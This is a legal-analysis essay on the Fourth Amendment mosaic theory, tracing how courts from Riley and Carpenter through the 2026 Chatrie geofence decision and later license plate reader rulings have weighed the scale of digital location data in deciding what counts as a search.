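*Riley v. California* (2014) concerned a large store of information that nobody had collected by surveillance. Police had long been allowed to search whatever an arrested person was carrying, such as a wallet or a packet of cigarettes, and the government argued that a phone was no different. Chief Justice Roberts replied that nobody could carry every letter they had received and every photograph they had taken, whereas an ordinary smartphone held "millions of pages of text". The old permission was tolerable partly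 because people could carry only a limited amount. The Court therefore held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest.

In *Riley*, the Court relied on the volume of data that phones can hold, but its rule does not depend on how much a particular phone contains. One of the two defendants had a smartphone and the other had a simpler flip phone, and the Court gave both the same protection. An officer therefore doesn't have to guess how much data is on a phone. The Court could draw this simple line because everyone agreed that looking through a phone was a search. It expressly left open whether collecting a lot of digital information could turn something into a search when it would not otherwise be one.

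The Supreme Court took up that question in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of robbing shops around Detroit and obtained his phone's location records from two phone companies without a warrant. A phone connects to nearby radio masts, and the companies log which mast it used and when. One company's records covered 127 days, and the two companies together supplied 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining the records was a search. It also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, because a phone reports its location automatically and people can hardly avoid carrying one.

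Roberts's majority opinion drew on every component of scale. He emphasised the length of the record and how much it could reveal about a person's life. He called phone tracking "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" compared with older methods, and said police could get the records at "practically no expense". This efficiency was one of the Court's reasons for ruling against the police, although thirty-five years earlier, in *Knotts*, the Court had said that a complaint about police efficiency had no constitutional foundation.

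Roberts added that phone location records let police look into the past, which a tracking device on a car cannot do. Police who attach a device must already suspect the driver, and they learn only where he goes from then on. Phone companies had kept location records for up to five years, so police could pick a suspect today and find out where he had been long before anyone suspected him. The companies were logging all 400 million devices in the country, and Roberts thought it critical that this capacity "runs against everyone". If every device produced as many location points as Carpenter's did, that would be about 40 billion a day. The number of people therefore mattered even though the police had requested only a few suspects' records, because nobody could know that they were outside the system.

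The Court did not say which of these facts was necessary. It held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, and declined to say whether a shorter period would be. It did not explain why privacy should change on the seventh day. The figure came from the investigation, where prosecutors had asked the second company for seven days of records and received two. The majority also declined to rule on live phone tracking, ordinary security cameras, or "tower dumps", in which police obtain records of every phone that used a particular mast.

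Brazeal reads *Carpenter* as a response to the falling cost of surveillance. He notes that even the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, could not afford a microphone in every home, much less people to listen to them all. The falling cost explains much of Roberts's reasoning, but it is hard to turn into a holding. The seven-day figure measures duration, so it would stay the same if phone records became expensive again.

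In *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* (2021), Wilson reads *Carpenter* as setting out a more orderly, two-step test. A court first asks whether that kind of data, when combined, could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy, and then whether the data in the case before it did. The *Jones* concurrences had skipped the first step and considered the particular month of tracking. Wilson found that many lower courts after *Carpenter* gave the most weight to the kind of data. That makes the rule easier to predict, because an officer knows what kind of record he wants before he knows what it will show. It also makes the quantity of data matter less, even though a kind of data that can reveal a great deal about someone's life over a year may reveal almost nothing over an hour.

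In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts considered number plate readers on the two road bridges to Cape Cod. The judges accepted that enough cameras in enough places could amount to a search, but held that four cameras at the ends of two bridges did not. The decision depended on coverage, meaning how much of a driver's movements the cameras could catch. As Wilson notes, the judges said they could not specify how detailed a picture of those movements would be too much.

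### Watching a whole city

Baltimore tested a system with far greater coverage in 2020. For six months, a contractor flew planes over the city in daylight, with cameras that photographed about 32 square miles once a second. The planes covered roughly 90 percent of the city. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot backwards or forwards in time from a shooting or robbery, and use street cameras and plate readers to help identify the person. The contractor kept the images for 45 days. A community group called Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle and two residents sued, although the police had not singled any of them out.

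The trial judge refused to stop the flights. Wilson notes that the judge declined to treat the images as one continuous record because the planes "will not fly at night". An analyst who followed a dot until dark might not know which dot was the same person the next morning. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that decision by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Chief Judge Gregory reasoned that gaps in the record did not stop police from identifying people, because most people begin and end the day at home and follow similar routines in between. Once analysts connected a dot to an address, they could use the stored images to find the person again on another day. The majority held that accessing the data was a search because it let police draw conclusions from the whole of a person's movements.

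Baltimore's system was unusual in how many people it recorded. Gregory compared it to attaching an ankle monitor to everyone in the city. But the majority's reasoning still relied on duration. It distinguished short-term tracking, which police could have done before digital technology, from prolonged tracking that reveals habits. Baltimore's system counted as prolonged tracking because it stored 45 days of images, even though police usually asked for tracks covering only a few hours. If the contractor had recorded the entire city for one afternoon and then erased the images, it would have photographed just as many people at once, but the residents would have had a much weaker case.

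Under the ruling, what police could learn from the stored data also mattered more than how they had used it so far. None of the residents had to show that an analyst had followed their dot. Norfolk is in the same circuit, so the judge who considered its license plate readers had to apply this precedent, but still ruled for the city.

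## What do critics of the mosaic theory object to, and what are the replies?

Kerr's main objection to the mosaic theory is that judges have no workable way to decide when gathering facts becomes a search. He predicted this kind of trouble in 2012, the year five justices showed sympathy for the theory in *Jones*. The Norfolk judge had the Baltimore ruling to follow, but no figure for how many cameras would be too many. Kerr accepts that police who combine many facts about a suspect can learn intimate details of his life. But he notes that people used to regard this as good police work, since officers have to gather facts without a warrant before they can justify asking for one.

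### Kerr's questions

A judge who adopts the mosaic theory must decide what people are entitled to expect, and the judges in the *Jones* litigation gave three answers. The *Maynard* panel considered what a stranger might observe, Alito considered how people expect police to investigate, and Sotomayor considered what the government could find out "more or less at will". Kerr thinks ordinary people's expectations are a poor guide, because few of them know how police investigate and many have learned about it from television. If rights depended on those expectations, a popular series could shrink or expand everyone's constitutional rights depending on how it portrayed the police. The objection is weaker against *Carpenter*, where the majority relied heavily on how much phone records reveal.

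Police also conduct surveillance in three stages. They collect information, analyse it and then use it, and courts have traditionally applied the Fourth Amendment only to the first stage. If a mosaic exists only once somebody has put the pieces together, a city could perhaps photograph every car for years without conducting a search, as long as nobody looked at the photographs. If a private company collects the data and the police only analyse it, a judge would also have to decide whether the Amendment applies, since it binds only the government.

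The length of surveillance is hard to measure even after a court has chosen a limit. Suppose the limit is seven days, and police leave a GPS device on a car for 28 days but set it to record for only one hour a day. The surveillance could be counted as 28 days or as 28 hours. Or suppose police track a suspect for five days, give up, and track him for another three when they reopen the case years later. Kerr asks whether the first five days still count, or whether a mosaic has a "half-life". *Masterpiece or Mess* (Fairbanks 2021) describes a version of the first puzzle in a Baltimore case, where the appeal judges who first heard it disagreed about which period mattered. The majority looked at the twelve hours a day during which the planes could follow someone, while Chief Judge Gregory, then in dissent, looked at the 45 days of images that police could consult.

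Courts must also choose which surveillance methods to count. The police who investigated Jones used GPS, phone records, a camera outside his nightclub and officers who followed him. A court could count all of these or only the electronic ones, and it could set a different limit for each because some are more precise. The theory might also cover records that don't show location, such as a list of everyone a suspect emailed or several months of his card payments.

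Once surveillance counts as a search, police will often need a warrant. A warrant must describe the place that officers will search, but a mosaic covers wherever the suspect goes. It is also unclear what police should have to show to establish probable cause. In 2011, a federal magistrate in Maryland refused to let investigators locate a fugitive through GPS and phone data. They had shown that the tracking would probably find him, but the magistrate required probable cause to believe that his location was evidence of a crime. This difficulty has proved less serious than Kerr feared. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court simply held that police generally need a warrant for phone location records.

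A court that finds a violation still has to decide which evidence to exclude. Under the exclusionary rule, prosecutors generally can't use evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search. If police track a car for ten days under a seven-day limit, a judge could exclude all ten days or only the last three. The choice matters if on day two, while the tracking was still lawful, the suspect drove to the house where he kept his drugs. It is also unclear who can challenge the tracking. In one heroin case that Kerr describes, police tracked three cars shared by three men, one for two months, one for a few days and one for two days. Each man might be able to challenge all the tracking, only the part that recorded him, or only the tracking of a car he usually drove.

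### Ten days, two agencies and three tools

The grouping problem is the hardest of these questions, as an example adapted from one of Kerr's shows. Suppose seven days of tracking counts as a search. State police suspect a man of dealing drugs and track his car by GPS on days one to five. Federal agents investigating him separately track the car by GPS on day six, obtain his phone's location records for days seven to nine, and send officers to follow him on day ten.

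| What the court counts together | Longest total | Search? |
|---|---|---|
| All tracking by both agencies | 10 days | Yes |
| Electronic tracking by both agencies | 9 days | Yes |
| Each tool separately, for both agencies | 6 days (GPS) | No |
| Each agency separately, with all its tools | 5 days | No |

The man loses the same amount of privacy in every row. If the court counts both agencies' tracking together, the search begins on day seven. Federal agents who had never heard of the state investigation would think it was only their second day. If the court counts each agency separately, the two could take turns tracking him indefinitely without it becoming a search, unless their earlier turns also counted.

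Tools can also overlap. If the agents had also obtained phone records for three of six days of GPS tracking, a court would have to choose between counting each calendar day once, for a total of six, and adding the days covered by each tool, for a total of nine.

How often grouping matters depends on the limit. If the limit were 48 hours, each agency would have exceeded it alone, and the answer would be yes in every row. Grouping changes the outcome only when each separate total is below the limit and the combined total reaches it. A low limit therefore leads to fewer disputes over grouping, but it also covers much more routine police work.

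Rosenzweig (*In Defense of the Mosaic Theory*, 2017) would count different sources together if police intended to build a large collection of data. In the example, this would depend on whether the two agencies were cooperating. He admits that grouping is the hardest of Kerr's practical questions. His answer is not very satisfying, because police mostly intend to solve a case and may build up a detailed record of someone's life without planning to.

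### Why seven days and not six?

Justice Scalia objected in *Jones* that Justice Alito had not explained his four-week mark. He asked what a court should say about two days of tracking a man suspected of selling stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist. Justice Kennedy made a similar objection in his *Carpenter* dissent. The majority had suggested that police might not need a warrant for less than seven days of phone records, but it had not explained why, or how a court should choose the limit for other data such as browsing history.

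Rosenzweig replies that the law is full of somewhat arbitrary lines. Scalia had drawn one himself in *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), where his opinion let police resume questioning a suspect who has asked for a lawyer once the suspect has been out of custody for 14 days. Nobody could derive the 14-day period from the Constitution, but police can easily apply it. Arbitrariness alone is therefore a weak objection to a number, but it becomes a stronger one when each court has to pick its own, because courts will pick different numbers.

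Legislators can avoid that by enacting one number for everybody. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor who supports the mosaic theory, drafted a model statute to do this. As Kerr describes it, police would have to meet different standards depending on how long the surveillance lasts, with cutoffs such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. Slobogin would apply his limits to officers watching someone in person as well as to machines. This is consistent, since both can learn the same things, but it would regulate many ordinary stakeouts. Kerr also notes that Slobogin proposes these numbers as legislation and does not claim to find them in the Fourth Amendment.

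Some researchers have looked for a number that is not arbitrary. In *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues combined the mosaic theory with machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. They cited the Nokia Mobile Data Challenge, a competition in which researchers estimated facts such as a phone user's gender from location history alone. Bellovin, a computer scientist, puts the "mosaic point" where a program can deduce, accurately enough, things that nobody directly observed. A week of tracking appears to be about enough. According to Columbia Engineering's *Using Computers to Influence the Law*, people's weekend movements are fairly regular too, so a week can reveal a surprising amount about how a person lives.

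This is good evidence that a mosaic is real, and there is a case for choosing a week, since it is the shortest period that always includes both working days and a weekend. But the evidence doesn't establish a legal limit. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a program correctly identifies people's employers 60 percent of the time after three days of data, 80 percent after seven and 90 percent after fourteen. Someone still has to decide what level of accuracy should set the limit. The limit would also depend on what is being inferred, since a program might find a person's home in a few days but need months to detect a quarterly hospital appointment.

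Rosenzweig also relies on predictive analytics, but he says that programs need two or three months of data to identify a home or office with high accuracy, about ten times as long as the Columbia estimate. He would let the limit change as the technology improves. That would keep the law in line with what police can learn, but officers would have to follow advances in software to know whether they needed a warrant.

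His own application of the theory shows how much the result depends on describing the surveillance correctly. Before *Carpenter* was decided, he thought Carpenter should lose because he believed police had only checked which phones were near the robberies. He added that three months of Carpenter's own location data would be different, and the FBI in fact had more than that.

### Changing the rule instead of counting

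Kerr thinks courts should keep technology from eroding privacy. He argues that judges have long done this through what he calls equilibrium adjustment. When a new technology makes crimes much harder to solve, they loosen the Fourth Amendment rules, and when it gives police much more power, they tighten them. He compares them to a driver who presses the accelerator uphill and eases off downhill to keep the same speed. His view is close to the argument from a lapsed assumption. He agrees with supporters of the mosaic theory that computers have upset the old balance, but disagrees with them about how to restore it.

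Under the mosaic theory, the same technique is sometimes a search and sometimes not, which Kerr calls an "awkward halfway measure". He wants judges to decide that a technique is always a search or never one. His model is *Katz*, in which the Court protected every private call from a phone booth rather than letting agents listen for a few days before they needed a warrant. For GPS, judges could either keep the *Knotts* rule that tracking a car on public roads is not a search, or abandon it and treat the first minute of tracking as a search as well as the fourth week.

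After *Carpenter*, Kerr proposed a more detailed version, which Wilson summarises. A type of record would qualify for protection if nobody could have collected it before the digital age, if people create it without a meaningful choice, and if it tends to reveal an intimate portrait of a person's life. Police would then conduct a search whenever they learned any fact from such a record, even a single location. This category rule applies to a kind of data whatever the amount. A judge would still have to consider how much the data could reveal in bulk, but only once for each kind of record. In the ten-day example, the federal agents would need a warrant for the first phone record, whatever the state police had been doing.

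Rosenzweig thinks the mosaic theory is flawed but prefers it to this alternative. If all phone location records are protected, he sees no principled reason not to protect bank records, travel records and emails, which investigators rely on in almost every modern case. The mosaic theory would at least let police keep using small amounts of data without a warrant. His argument assumes that judges could not distinguish between kinds of records. Kerr's three conditions are meant to help them do so, though bank records might well meet all three.

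In *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), Gray and Citron also propose a test that doesn't depend on counting, but theirs judges the technology instead of the records. A court would ask whether officers with unrestricted access to a technology could watch people broadly and indiscriminately. It would consider how much the technology can observe, how easily the government can expand its use, and what it costs. A drone can cost as little as $300, films everyone beneath it and is hard to notice, so Gray and Citron would apply the Fourth Amendment to police drones generally. Police would not always need a warrant. Courts and legislators would work out suitable restrictions for each technology, as Congress did for wiretaps after *Katz*.

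The rule would not cover officers who follow someone in person, however long they did so and however many agencies took part, because no government could afford to follow everybody that way. In the ten-day example, the GPS tracking and the phone records would be searches from the start, but the officers on day ten would not be conducting one. The rule removes the grouping problem and makes unit cost part of the legal test.

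The drawback is that a court would judge police by what a technology could do, not by what they had done with it. In a passage from *United States v. Karo* (1984) that Kerr quotes, the Supreme Court said it had never treated "potential, as opposed to actual, invasions of privacy" as searches. The Alabama judge who upheld a Flock query in 2026 took the same view when he refused to rule on anything but the facts before him. The test also leaves courts with a difficult line to draw, because four plate readers on the bridges to Cape Cod use the same technology as 120,000 across the country. A court that judges the technology must restrict both, while one that judges the network must decide how many cameras are too many, as in Norfolk.

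Kerr would leave much of this to legislators, who can hold hearings, pick arbitrary numbers and correct their mistakes. Congress protected bank records in 1978, two years after the Supreme Court had declined to in *Miller*, and it regulated the recording of dialled numbers in 1986, after *Smith*. Kerr worries that legislators will do less if judges seem to have taken charge. He notes that bills on GPS tracking stalled after *Jones*, but concedes that this proves little. Later events don't settle the matter either. Virginia's restrictions on plate readers took effect seven years after *Carpenter*, but by then nearly every court to consider plate queries had held that they were not searches, and Kerr would expect legislators to act when courts have declined to.

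### What judges did after *Carpenter*

*The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (Tokson, 2021) analysed all 857 federal and state judgments that applied *Carpenter* from June 2018 to the end of March 2021. In 217 of them, the court clearly decided whether police had conducted a search. Judges mentioned the amount of data in 116 of those rulings and how revealing the data was in 93, and both factors were strongly correlated with who won. In one case, a federal appeals court held that police had not conducted a search by hiding a camera near the door of a suspect's flat, noting that the camera had recorded only four short clips in six hours.

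Other aspects of scale mattered less. Judges only occasionally discussed the low cost of the surveillance, though it generally influenced them when they did. They rarely considered how many people the surveillance affected, and that number had almost no effect on results. Several judges called it irrelevant, although Roberts had treated it as critical in *Carpenter*. That ruling was partly about mass surveillance, but the lower courts applied it mostly to how much police had learned about one defendant. Tokson's figures can't prove that the amount of data decided the cases, because judges may mention whichever factors support a conclusion they have already reached, though he found that they often ignored other factors that supported the same conclusion.

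Few judges said they were applying the mosaic theory. Wilson found the word "mosaic" in only about fifteen Fourth Amendment decisions between *Carpenter* and late March 2021. Most judges who considered the amount of data did so without settling the questions on Kerr's list.

Tokson concludes that *Carpenter* appears to be workable. Hardly any judge criticised it, and only 29 of the 217 rulings relied on the third-party doctrine so strongly that they arguably conflicted with it. But courts can all accept a precedent and still disagree about what it requires. On phone location records, they disagreed a great deal:

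- In Massachusetts, the state's highest court held that obtaining more than six hours of records is a search.
- In the Bronx, a trial judge held that two days of records was not a search.
- In Queens, another New York trial judge held that three days was, because it hardly differed from seven.
- In South Carolina, an appeals court held that five days was.

So a person in Boston had protection after an afternoon and evening, while a person in the Bronx still had none after two days. The Queens judge's reasoning about three days would also apply to two, since two days hardly differs from three, and the same step could be repeated until no time was left. Fairbanks notes that the Massachusetts judges gave little explanation for choosing six hours, beyond saying that a clear rule was important. Their ruling is still the easiest of these for a police officer to follow.

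Some courts have refused to make the amount of surveillance decide whether it is a search. Washington's Supreme Court saw "no rational point to draw the line" and held that locating a phone in real time is always a search, as Wilson reports. That gave people in Washington more protection than the mosaic theory would have, but rejecting the theory can also give people less. Fairbanks compared rulings on pole cameras, which police fix to utility poles to watch a house. Every court that did not consider duration held that using them was never a search, while a Colorado court that did consider it held that three months of filming was one. If judges must rule that a technique is either always or never a search, they may well choose never when it seems harmless in small amounts.

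### Which objections survive

The disagreement among courts supports Kerr's claim that judges would struggle to set a limit. It doesn't show that every limit is unworkable, since police in Massachusetts have a fixed time limit they can apply.

A more serious problem is that police may not know whether they are conducting a search until they have finished. Fairbanks gives the example of a license plate database, which might hold no photographs of a car or hundreds. If the number of photographs decides whether the query was a search, an officer finds out only from the results. One Georgia judge advised getting a warrant whenever in doubt. That works if the officer already has probable cause, but officers often run such queries to find a suspect. The problem is much smaller if the limit depends on dates, because an officer who asks for the last three days of records knows the period before running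 the query.

Uncertainty can also leave defendants without a remedy. Under the good-faith exception, courts let prosecutors use evidence from an unconstitutional search if the police reasonably relied on existing law. Kerr expected this to cover many mosaic searches, because officers could hardly be blamed for breaking an unclear rule. Tokson counted 399 judgments that applied *Carpenter* in substance, and in 144 of them, or 36 percent, the court relied on the exception without deciding whether there had been a search. The count is weaker support for Kerr's prediction than it appears, because most of those cases involved police who had obtained phone records without a warrant, the practice that *Carpenter* itself ruled out, and they would have had the same excuse if the Court had adopted a clear rule.

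The strongest objection to a limit based on quantity is still the difficulty of deciding which records to count together. Slobogin's fixed durations and Bellovin's one-week limit don't determine whether two agencies' records should be combined, although Slobogin's lower limits would make the question arise less often. Category rules avoid the question by treating the smallest use of a technique like the largest. The Supreme Court rejected a time limit for phone location data in *Chatrie*, but a category rule for plate readers could require an officer to get a warrant just to check whether a particular car had passed one junction in the last hour.

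## Why did the Supreme Court reject a time limit in 2026?

On 29 June 2026, five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that police conduct a search whenever they obtain someone's phone location records from a company, however short the period. The government had argued that obtaining two hours of location data was too small an intrusion to count as a search. The justices rejected that argument partly because the police had picked those two hours out of a record of almost everywhere the phone had been.

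### One robbery and 19 phones

A man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 on 20 May 2019. Camera footage and witnesses suggested that he had been talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones in a particular area at a particular time. This one covered the area within 150 metres of the credit union, including a church.

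The warrant covered Google's Location History, a service that over 500 million people had switched on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres or so, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. That comes to about 720 positions a day, compared with 101 in the phone company records in *Carpenter*. Google handed over the data in three steps:

1. It gave the police anonymous data for every phone inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
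2. The police chose nine of these, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, both inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google identified their users. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

Police had adopted this technique quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

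The trial judge thought the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. On appeal, the full Fourth Circuit split seven to seven over whether the police had conducted a search at all. In the Supreme Court, Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason, and Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. Kavanaugh had joined Sentelle's dissent in 2010, but he could join Kagan's opinion without contradicting it, because her opinion protects even a small part of the record and so doesn't rely on adding together parts that are unprotected on their own.

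### Why two hours were enough

The government argued that a short record can't show the patterns of a private life. A single stop at a doctor's office, for example, doesn't reveal why the patient went. It also relied on *Knotts*, where police had tracked a beeper for hours. Kagan replied that a single trip to an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can reveal a great deal. Police can also draw a circle around a gun show or a political rally and see who came. The Midlothian data support her, since three of the nine phones in the second step had travelled to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital.

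Her second argument was that the Fourth Amendment applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house, and the agents in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes of calls. These examples give her argument limited support, because the law already protected the whole inside of a house and *Katz* protected private calls as such, so it didn't matter how much the police had learned. The dispute in this case was whether the law protects a short record of someone's movements, and *Knotts* suggests that it doesn't protect a drive on public roads.

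But people also take their phones indoors. The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, though it pointed out that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan answered that a search is lawful or unlawful when it starts, whatever it turns up, because an officer can't know beforehand what the data will show. This is a good reason to have a rule that officers can apply before they ask for the records.

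Her remaining argument is the most relevant to scale. Officers who can choose any two hours from a complete record have what she called a "virtual panopticon", after a prison designed so that a guard could see into every cell. A year of Location History contains 4,380 separate two-hour periods for each user, and police can wait to see which one matters. An officer who tails a man for two hours has to choose both the man and the hours in advance. To get the Midlothian data by tailing people, police would have had to follow everyone near the credit union before the robbery. The need to choose in advance is a better answer than cost alone to Gorsuch's question about the officer who tails a suspect.

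Kagan discussed the practical problems of a time limit in a footnote. She asked whether the limit would be two hours, six hours, one day or six days, and how often the clock would reset. Under a six-hour limit, an officer might ask for data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. Separate state and federal investigations might each get their own six hours. Kerr had asked much the same questions in 2012 and recommended a category rule like Kagan's, but he had hoped for the opposite result. In his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), he supported the government and argued that the police had probably not searched Chatrie's papers. After the decision, in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion "surprising" and suggested that people may now have more constitutional privacy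 on their phones than in their homes.

### A category has edges too

Alito thought the Court should not have decided the case. The police had obtained a warrant, so the good-faith exception would almost certainly keep the evidence admissible. Google had also moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and could no longer answer geofence warrants. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also says Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling. But it notes that many other apps, including the Starbucks app, still collect location data, and the ruling would normally require a warrant for those records too.

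On the merits, Alito's best point is that the time limit came from *Carpenter* itself. The *Carpenter* majority had stressed the "whole" of a person's movements, contrasted it with following someone for a "brief stretch", and called its ruling narrow. Alito wrote that two hours was "surely" too short, the same word he had used in *Jones* to say that four weeks was too long. He describes the reasoning in *Carpenter* fairly, but the Court had expressly left periods under seven days undecided, so Kagan's majority could rule on a shorter period without overruling anything.

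He argued that a category rule raises awkward questions too, though he did not deny that a time limit does. Police still don't need a warrant for bank records under *Miller*, although card payments can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or gave money to a church. Alito asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and payments on Venmo, an app for sending money to friends. An Apple Pay record is even harder to classify, because it records a payment but may also contain the phone's location. Companies such as Google increasingly hold all these kinds of data about the same person and have reasons to combine them.

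These difficulties cause less trouble than the ones in Kagan's footnote. Once a court has ruled on Apple Pay records, every officer it binds knows the answer. Questions about a time limit come up again in each investigation, because the answers depend on what other officers have already obtained. But courts may take a long time to rule on all the categories. The Supreme Court took eight years to get from ruling on phone company records to ruling on Google's, even though the two kinds of data are very similar.

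How the government obtains the data may also matter. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove considers whether officials may buy personal data from a broker after *Chatrie*, and answers "maybe."

Consent is another possible weak point. The government said that only about a third of Google's account holders had switched on Location History, and argued that those who did had shared their movements voluntarily. It suggested that the case would be much closer if 80 percent had done so. Kagan objected that neither users nor police could tell in advance which services had passed such a test. She thought that people who use ordinary phone services don't really "share" their data, but she also observed that Google's prompt hadn't told users how often it would record them. Neil Buchanan, in Dorf on Law's *A Few Somewhat Random Reactions to the Court's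 Latest Term, Part One*, calls that remark a "time bomb" because companies can write fuller prompts and then argue that users consented. He may be too pessimistic, since the remark was only part of her answer, but a future Court could use it to narrow the ruling.

### Gorsuch on property, Jackson on the warrant

Gorsuch reached the same result without relying on how much data the police wanted, so only five justices supported the reasoning about what a complete database lets police do. He considered Location History Chatrie's own property, and therefore one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. Google's terms called it the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. On this view, the police searched it when they made Google look through it, whether they wanted a minute of data or a year. The approach is simple, but it would probably do little for drivers,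 who have no comparable right to edit or delete the pictures that plate readers take of their cars.

Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have gone further and held the warrant invalid, at least for its second and third steps. The warrant let officers decide whose data to examine more closely without returning to a magistrate. They first asked for additional data and account details on all 19 phones, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

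The majority sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. The number of people affected, which lower courts mostly ignored after *Carpenter*, could matter there. The government treats Google's database as the place searched, and the police had good reason to think it held evidence of the robbery. If a court instead considers the grounds for searching each person's data, it will find that the police had very little against most of the 19. Chatrie compares the first step to a general warrant, the open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent.

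In August, a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Chatrie* in ruling that tower dumps are unconstitutional general warrants, as Smalley reports. If other courts extend this ruling to geofences, police will need, except in emergencies, a warrant that no judge can issue. A rule that seems only to require permission would then in effect ban searching a crowd to find a suspect.

### Is the mosaic theory finished?

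The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory. This is largely right for phone location data. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* likewise reads the decision as covering phone tracking of any length. Because obtaining even the first location point is a search, nobody has to add up days or decide whether two agencies' requests count together.

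But the majority still needed scale to explain why this kind of record deserves protection. Kagan emphasised how often Google recorded each phone, how far back police could look, how little effort a search took, and how many people and places they could examine. These are all facts about the database and don't depend on how much the police took from it. A judge considering a new kind of record will have to ask similar questions. TeachPrivacy, Solove's blog, lists an "exhaustive chronicle" of someone's life among the kinds of data that may now fall outside the third-party doctrine, and whether a record is exhaustive is a matter of degree.

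So the better reading is that courts still have to measure scale, but they measure the database instead of the request. This reasoning is close to Gray and Citron's proposal to judge a surveillance technology by what it makes possible, but the search in *Chatrie* happened when the police obtained the data. Google had the capability for years without violating the Fourth Amendment, which does not bind the company.

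John Wrench of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, sees a larger change. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court's New Katz* (2026), he argues that the Court now applies the privacy test from *Katz* in light of principles from the founding era. Under this approach, older cases would extend to new technology only where their reasoning fits those principles. That would leave less room for *Knotts*, which police rely on in most disputes over plate readers. The Institute represents the residents suing Norfolk, so it has an interest in this reading.

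### Number plates since *Chatrie*

License plate readers are a useful test because the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on them. If the amount of data no longer matters, judges should hold that querying a plate database is either always a search or never a search. If the database's capability matters, they should examine the camera network and give little weight to the number of photographs a query returned.

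Before *Chatrie*, judges often counted photographs. A ruling excerpted in *N.D.Ohio*, a post on a Fourth Amendment website, lists the numbers from earlier cases, including two images in one, about two dozen over ten weeks in another, and 106 over four and a half months in a third. In one case, a single Flock query returned 2,500 results, the most the system would show. The Ohio judge let the police use their evidence but warned that police risked losing such evidence if they gathered it without a warrant, because they had gone much further than in most earlier cases.

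The first license plate ruling after *Chatrie* was still based partly on how much the police had obtained, which Kagan had treated as the wrong question for phones. Kerr described the case in a September 2026 post for Reason. Police in California investigating two kidnappings had queried the Flock cameras of two cities and obtained four photographs from each city. The federal judge held that this was not a search because the photographs could not produce an "all-encompassing record" of where the defendant had been, although two hours of Location History could not have produced one either.

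Judge Hill's Oklahoma ruling of 1 October comes closer to Kagan's approach. A Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signalling and searched Flock's national database because her car had a California plate. After stopping her, he used the sightings to question her about her travels, then searched the car and found methamphetamine. Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. She stressed that the system records every vehicle that passes a connected camera, whether or not anyone suspects the driver, and provides each vehicle's history on demand. She answered the argument that drivers are in plain view by noting that people carrying phones often are too.

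How the two searches compare depends on what a judge measures. At one position every two minutes, two hours of Location History contain about 60 points. Kyle's query returned a little over fifty sightings, so the police obtained about the same number of records in each case. But a month of Location History would contain about 21,600 points, over 400 times as many as Flock had on Kyle's car. Hill accepted that plate cameras are less detailed than phones but still held that the deputy needed a warrant.

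She thinks officers need a warrant for some plate searches, but she did not adopt a full category rule. In her view, the system becomes "constitutionally problematic" when it lets police catalogue someone's movements "over an extended period of time". A month is evidently long enough, but an Oklahoma deputy who wants three days of sightings still has to guess whether that requires a warrant, which is the problem Kagan's footnote was meant to avoid.

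Judge Lewis, who refused to follow her in November, relied on *Knotts* and pointed out that a plate system records a car only when it passes a camera. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* makes a similar argument, contrasting plate photographs with the 101 positions a day in *Carpenter*. That contrast is accurate for now, but it will weaken as the company sells more cameras.

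Lewis and Hill can both find support in *Chatrie*. Kagan gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not apply to Google's data: the beeper was rudimentary, and it had followed a car only on public roads. A national network of plate readers is not rudimentary, which supports Hill, but it records only what happens on roads and in other places open to view, which supports Lewis. Kagan did not need to say which reason would have been enough alone, because Location History differed from the beeper in both respects.

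In his November survey of the plate cases, Tokson argues that recent federal and state rulings indicate the cameras are unconstitutional. That goes further than the rulings justify. The California decision had already favoured the other side, Lewis ruled about two weeks after the survey appeared, and Flock says that several other recent decisions in Oklahoma also favour it. Tokson also reports that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts. A city council can do that without deciding what counts as a search or how many cameras would be too many.

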